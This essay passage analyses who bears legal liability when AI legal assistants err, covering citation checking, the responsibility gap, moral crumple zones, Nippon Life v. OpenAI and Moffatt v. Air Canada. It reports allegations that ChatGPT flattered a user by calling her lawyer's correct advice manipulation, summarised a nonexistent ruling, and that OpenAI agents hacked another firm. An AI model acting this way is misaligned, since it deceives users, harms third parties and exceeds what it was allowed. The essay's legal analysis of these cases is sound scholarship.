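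The case for a duty to use AI is strongest for narrow tasks that a lawyer can check easily, such as looking for precedents that contradict the lawyer's argument or searching 50,000 emails for a relevant one. It is weaker for whole briefs, because coaches are still much less dependable on complete assignments than on short questions. Confidentiality can also be a good reason not to use AI. A judge in Manhattan ruled this year that a defendant who had prepared his case with a general-purpose chatbot had given up the legal protection for those conversations.

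It can be hard to prove that the missing search caused the loss, because a court would have to ask what the tools available at the time would have found, and the company may have withdrawn them before the trial. The client's new lawyer can show the jury that the newest model finds the winning argument in the old file in ten seconds. This demonstration is persuasive but mostly irrelevant, because the earlier lawyer didn't have that model.

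### Checking a coach that is better than its checker

The duty to verify everything arose when coaches routinely invented cases. Some coaches now answer legal questions better than most lawyers, so requiring lawyers to check every answer may seem wasteful, or even harmful, because a lawyer might replace a correct answer in a brief with a wrong one.

Whether that worry is justified depends on what the lawyer is checking. It takes no legal talent to look up in a database whether a case exists and contains a given quotation, and the lookup almost never gives a false alarm. The lawyer should do this even with a very good coach. If a brief has 40 citations and the coach invents only one in a thousand, the chance of at least one invention is still about 4%. At a minute per lookup and $300 an hour, checking all 40 costs about $200. With a penalty like the $17,200 in fees in Alabama, a 4% risk means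 an average loss of about $670, before counting what the client might lose.

A lawyer could reasonably give that job to software if it retrieves the actual text from a reliable source instead of relying on a model's answer. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker to go with his database. The lawyer would still have a duty to know what the tool actually checks, as the State Farm lawyer's mistake shows.

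Reading each case to see if it supports the argument is slower and takes judgment. At 15 minutes each, 40 cases take ten hours, or $3,000. The lawyer may also be worse at it than the coach. If the coach is wrong about 1% of its points and the lawyer catches 60% of those errors, the lawyer does more harm than good by wrongly changing more than about 0.6% of the correct points. Few people could be confident of staying under that limit across a long brief. But a lawyer who disagrees with the coach doesn't have to overrule it. They can look further, ask a specialist or put the point to a differently built system, which loses far fewer correct answers than deleting whatever seems wrong.

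The ABA already allows lawyers to check AI output less than completely outside court. In Opinion 512's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read every one by hand if they have tested the tool on a smaller sample and found its summaries accurate. Medicine is similar. A doctor can't look up whether a diagnosis is correct, and the trial by Everett and colleagues found no sign that doctors improved on the AI they worked with. It would be unreasonable to expect such a doctor to verify everything, but reasonable to expect them to examine the patient, notice symptoms missing from the AI's input and know how well the system performs on similar cases.

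For court filings, I would keep the lawyer's duty to read every case that the argument depends on. The judge and the opponent rely on the lawyer's signature, and would otherwise have to check the cases themselves at their own expense. The lawyer also controls how much there is to read. A coach will supply 40 precedents where eight would do, but the lawyer can file only the best eight, which take two hours to read.

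## When the maker of the coach shares the liability

In *Mata* and *Noland*, the courts fined the lawyers who filed the briefs. The companies behind the AI systems paid nothing because they had no part in the cases. Someone who loses money because of a coach's mistake may still want to sue the coach's maker, which is usually richer than the user and is the only party that can fix the system. The maker will probably reply that it couldn't have known what the coach would say.

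### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives a general version of that reply for machines that learn. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently.
2. The user of a learning machine can't predict or control its particular outputs.
3. Nor can the maker, because those outputs depend on what the machine has learned and where people use it.
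4. So when an output does harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.

When an ordinary product causes harm, it is clear who is responsible. If you use a candle properly and burn down your house, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. Everyone knows what a candle is supposed to do, which gives the user control. Matthias contrasts the candle with a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory.

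An AI coach fits the second premise well because a user can't tell in advance which answer will be wrong. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) applies the argument to language models that give advice. It adds that engineers, designers, service providers and users can each cite the system's complexity to play down their own part.

The third premise is weaker. A maker can't foresee what a chatbot will tell one particular person, but it can measure how often the chatbot invents cases or agrees with users who are upset. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they don't guarantee against errors. But the law seldom requires a maker to foresee each particular injury. A brewer who knows that one bottle in 100,000 contains broken glass is responsible for the injuries even without knowing who will be hurt. Matthias's lift also keeps learning while people use it, whereas a company whose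 model stays fixed between releases can test it on thousands of legal questions before selling it.

The user also controlled the earlier choice to rely on the coach, and the maker controlled the choice to sell it. Matthias concedes that a maker who doesn't properly advertise a machine's dangers might be responsible for selling it. It is harder to hold users responsible for relying on a machine when they have no alternative. One of Matthias's examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Requiring an expert to check each diagnosis would defeat the system's purpose, and the same is true of a chatbot that someone uses because they can't afford a lawyer.

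The law can also make someone pay without blaming them. An employer pays for its employees' negligence even if it chose and trained them well. Suppose one in 10,000 people who use a coach loses $20,000 because of its errors. The average loss is $2 per user, which the maker could add to the price, while an unlucky user would have to bear the whole $20,000. Paying doesn't make the maker morally at fault, so a gap in blame may remain. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls philosophers who think the gap can't be closed fatalists, and those who think existing institutions can absorb it deflationists. The deflationists have the better case on compensation, but a payment from an insurance fund doesn't give an injured person an explanation or an apology.

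### Blaming the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes a different danger, in which people find someone to blame but choose the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's most recent example is a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which one of Uber's self-driving cars, with a safety driver at the wheel, hit and killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. Within days the police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Federal investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that Uber's system disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time.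 The driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, while Uber faced no criminal charge. She shared the blame because she had looked away from the road, but she hadn't designed a job that required watching a machine for hours and reacting within seconds.

Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447. News reports emphasised the pilots' errors, but Airbus already knew that the speed sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. The stall warning also stopped when the plane's angle became extreme and came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

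The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the software rather than the technicians. The technicians had no way to know the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to find the cause before the accidents became public.

Elish writes about public perceptions rather than legal liability, but her examples suggest judging both by whether the person had the time, information and authority to catch the error. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata*, had all three, since he could have looked up the cases. A junior lawyer whose firm halves the time for each brief has less chance to catch an error, and a person with no legal training may not know what to look up.

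### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre had no legal training, and her dispute with an insurer has become one of the first tests of whether the maker of an AI coach is liable for the coach's legal work. The allegations below come from the complaint Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March, and no court has yet decided whether they are true.

Dela Torre's employer had a disability policy with Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. Nippon paid her benefits from 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, and stopped in November 2021 after deciding she was no longer disabled. She sued, then settled in January 2024. She took a payment, gave up all claims about the policy, and agreed to a dismissal "with prejudice", which meant she couldn't sue over them again.

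A year later Dela Torre told her lawyer she wanted to reopen the case. He replied on 7 January 2025 that this was impossible. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT said he was, and described his letter as an attempt to manipulate her emotionally. She fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement. It drafted a motion arguing that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had learned some of the terms too late.

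She filed the motion on 22 January and followed it with 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements. In February the judge refused to reopen the case, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then she had begun a second suit, against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. Nippon counts 44 motions and similar papers in that suit, plus 14 requests for the judge to accept statements as established facts. One paper cited a 2013 ruling that doesn't exist. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about the ruling, ChatGPT produced a summary of it. After Nippon's in-house lawyer got extra time because of injuries from an accident, Dela Torre asked the court to make him prove he was injured.

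Nippon wants $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a claimant. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so even a complete victory would probably bring far less. Nippon also asks the court to ban OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. It makes three claims:

- OpenAI interfered with a contract by inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement.
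- OpenAI aided her abuse of process, meaning her use of court procedures to harass Nippon.
- OpenAI practised law without a licence.

On 15 May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT can't practise law because it isn't a person and doesn't use any "legal knowledge or skill", according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI said Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to help, and that whether her arguments were appropriate was a matter for her and the judge. It added that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. According to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), OpenAI's position is that Nippon should complain about people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions.

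Nippon replied that a company is responsible for the tools it makes. It also argued that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors them. Nippon quoted OpenAI's description of its AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal when they hacked into another firm. The case was still pending on 9 October, according to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026).

OpenAI's argument works best against the interference claim, which requires that OpenAI knew of the settlement and meant to induce a breach. A company can store millions of conversations that none of its employees has read. In Nippon's own timeline, Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case before she turned to ChatGPT for legal help, which also weakens the claim. Nippon is probably right that she couldn't have filed so many papers without ChatGPT, but that shows help more than inducement.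 The abuse-of-process claim has a similar weakness, because the anger Nippon describes was Dela Torre's and OpenAI would have to have helped her knowingly.

Nippon also relies on an October 2025 change to OpenAI's terms, which Nippon says prohibited using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice for the first time. The change is weak evidence that OpenAI was at fault the previous January. US courts generally don't let claimants use a later safety measure to prove earlier fault, because that would discourage companies from making improvements.

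Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by praising ChatGPT's help to people without lawyers while calling it a mere text predictor. The two positions are partly compatible, since a legal handbook can be helpful without having intentions. But it is harder to believe that a system uses no legal skill when it can read a lawyer's letter, choose a procedural rule and draft a motion under it. Whether ChatGPT intended anything also matters much less if the claim is that OpenAI sold a defective product.

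### A chatbot on an airline's website

Air Canada tried almost the opposite defence. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the chatbot's reply, a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. But the reply linked to a page stating that the reduction didn't apply after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but didn't receive the reduction.

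In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, said Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that a chatbot is part of a company's website, and that customers have no duty to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

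Moffatt won by proving five things: Air Canada owed him a duty of care, its statement was misleading, it had been careless, he reasonably relied on the statement, and his reliance caused a loss. Against the maker of a general-purpose coach, it would often be easy to prove that a statement was misleading and careless, but harder to prove a duty of care and reasonable reliance. Air Canada set the fares it was describing and could easily have checked them. OpenAI doesn't make the rules for reopening a lawsuit, and it tells users in its terms not to rely on ChatGPT in this way.

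The case also concerned the company that deployed the chatbot, regardless of who built it. A law firm that put a chatbot on its website to answer clients' questions would be in Air Canada's position. The firm might recover any damages it paid from the chatbot's maker, but only if their contract allowed it.

### Four kinds of claim

A claim for misstatement, like Moffatt's, is one of four main ways to reach a company that makes or deploys a coach.

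| Claim | What the claimant has to show | Effect of a disclaimer | Effect of the user's carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care and took too little care | May weaken a user's claim, but doesn't bind outsiders | Reduces damages, sometimes to zero |
| Product liability | A defect caused a kind of harm that the law covers | A clear warning may make the product safe enough; general terms often can't exclude liability for injury | Usually reduces damages |
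| Licensing law | The company did work reserved for licensed professionals | Little, if it did the work anyway | Usually none |
| Misstatement | The user reasonably relied on a careless false statement | Can defeat the claim | Can defeat or reduce the claim |

Negligence is the most natural claim for a user, because it depends on whether the company took sensible precautions. A maker could have its coach look up every citation before displaying it, which would cost far less than a lost case. Nippon didn't claim negligence, perhaps because courts are reluctant to make a company pay for purely financial losses, especially those of someone who never used its product.

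Product liability usually doesn't require proof of carelessness, and European law is about to make clearer how it applies to AI. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers stand-alone software, online services and AI systems, according to Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024). The directive originally applied to products marketed after 9 December 2026, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date to 8 December. Products already on the market stay under the old rules unless they are substantially modified or updated, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). AI companies often replace their models, so most coaches may not stay under the old rules for long.

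The directive would not have compensated Nippon, because it compensates only natural persons, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains. It also wouldn't compensate the client whose lawyer files invented cases, because it covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, the usual result of bad legal advice.

Bad medical advice can cause physical injury, which the new European rules cover. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In Europe, a claimant with a similar case would still have to show that bad advice is a defect in a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled on a newspaper tip to leave grated horseradish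 on a sore joint for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader had followed the tip, but the court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also doesn't count information as a product. A claimant could answer that the software is the product, and that its tendency to produce the answers worried people want to hear is a design defect. That argument seems right, because the maker can test and change the design, whereas the newspaper's mistake was a single wrong word.

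Liability under licensing laws depends on whether the company did work that only licensed people may do. Kalish points out that a 1917 Illinois law bans corporations from providing legal services, which seems the obvious law to use against OpenAI. Nippon relied instead on an older law written for unlicensed individuals. In 1841 the state's supreme court said that law was meant to protect litigants from the mistakes and ignorance of "pretenders". That purpose would support a complaint by Dela Torre better than one by Nippon, her opponent.

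In 1967 New York's highest court allowed the sale of a book on avoiding probate because the book gave no advice to any particular person. ChatGPT allegedly advised one woman about one settlement, and if so, it acted more like a lawyer than a book. But banning such help would do more harm than compensating people for bad advice, because a ban would hurt people who can't get help elsewhere. In 2025, people without lawyers filed half of the new cases in the federal appeals courts, according to *GPT, Esquire*, and courts expect them to follow the same rules as lawyers.

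### Disclaimers and shared fault

In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the leading English case on misstatement, a bank gave a careless reference for one of its customers, and an advertising firm lost money by relying on it. The judges accepted that a careless statement could make someone liable, but the bank won because it had given the reference with a disclaimer, "without responsibility".

A disclaimer has less force against someone who has no real choice. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor missed an unsupported chimney in a modest house, and it later fell through the roof. The surveyor had disclaimed liability to the buyer, but the House of Lords held that the disclaimer was unreasonable, because ordinary buyers couldn't easily afford a second survey and surveyors knew that buyers relied on the first. Someone who asks a chatbot about an eviction because they can't pay a lawyer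 is in much the same position as that buyer.

Disclaimers also bind only people who agree to them. Dela Torre accepted OpenAI's terms, but Nippon didn't. OpenAI can still use the terms as evidence that it never intended anyone to break a settlement.

If both the user and the maker are at fault, most courts divide the loss. Suppose a user loses $200,000 and a jury finds the user 60% at fault and the maker 40%. Under a purely proportional rule, the user recovers $80,000. Illinois and most other American states give nothing to a claimant who is more than half at fault, so this user would recover nothing there. In Illinois, raising the user's share of the fault from 50% to 51% cuts the recovery from $100,000 to nothing, which gives makers a strong reason to argue that the user should have checked.

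Nippon isn't accused of carelessness, so the fault there would be divided between OpenAI and Dela Torre. Dela Torre describes herself as poor, so if OpenAI isn't liable, Nippon will probably bear most of the cost itself.

### Professionals and people who can't check

A maker can reasonably expect more checking from a lawyer than from a member of the public. The lawyer has a duty to verify what the coach writes, knows how to do it and carries insurance. American courts treat drug makers similarly, in that a maker can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors, because the doctor decides whether to prescribe. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing should therefore normally bear the loss.

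The maker should share the liability if the lawyer couldn't reasonably have found the fault, or if the maker led the lawyer not to look for it. The State Farm lawyer who wrongly believed that her AI platform checked its own citations would have had a good argument against the seller if it had told her so. In practice the contract may prevent this, because software companies often cap their liability to business customers at about what those customers paid.

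A layperson has no professional between them and the coach. The usual warning to consult a lawyer works only if the coach doesn't undermine the lawyer. If Nippon's account is true, Dela Torre's lawyer had given her correct advice, and ChatGPT told her that he was manipulating her. A general disclaimer in the terms of service is a poor safeguard against that. A reasonable maker would have the coach warn her, in the same reply, that a claim dismissed with prejudice can almost never be reopened.

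In February 2025 a judge told her in plain language that the case was over. She is much more responsible for the papers she filed after that than for the first motion, because she no longer needed legal training to see that the coach had been wrong. A court that divides fault could therefore give the maker a larger share of the early costs than of the later ones.

### Taking credit and answering for errors

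OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company, and in 2023 it publicised how well GPT-4 did on the bar exam. It may seem unfair for the company to take credit for a proof but leave the user solely responsible for a bad legal motion.

But the company did different things in the two cases. For the papers, it chose the problems, ran the model, selected the results and published them. If a proof is wrong, OpenAI should correct it, because it presented the proof as its own. Dela Torre chose her own problem, decided what to file and signed it, so taking credit for the proofs doesn't make OpenAI the author of her motion.

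Claims about ability are more relevant because they persuade people to rely on the product. If a company advertises its coach's legal skill, it is more reasonable for users to rely on the coach's legal answers, and the company's disclaimer is less convincing. OpenAI's statement in court that ChatGPT uses no legal skill is also hard to reconcile with the exam results.

Declining credit shouldn't protect a company from liability. A chainsaw maker doesn't get credit for a sculpture, but it still has to pay if a defective chain snaps and injures the sculptor.
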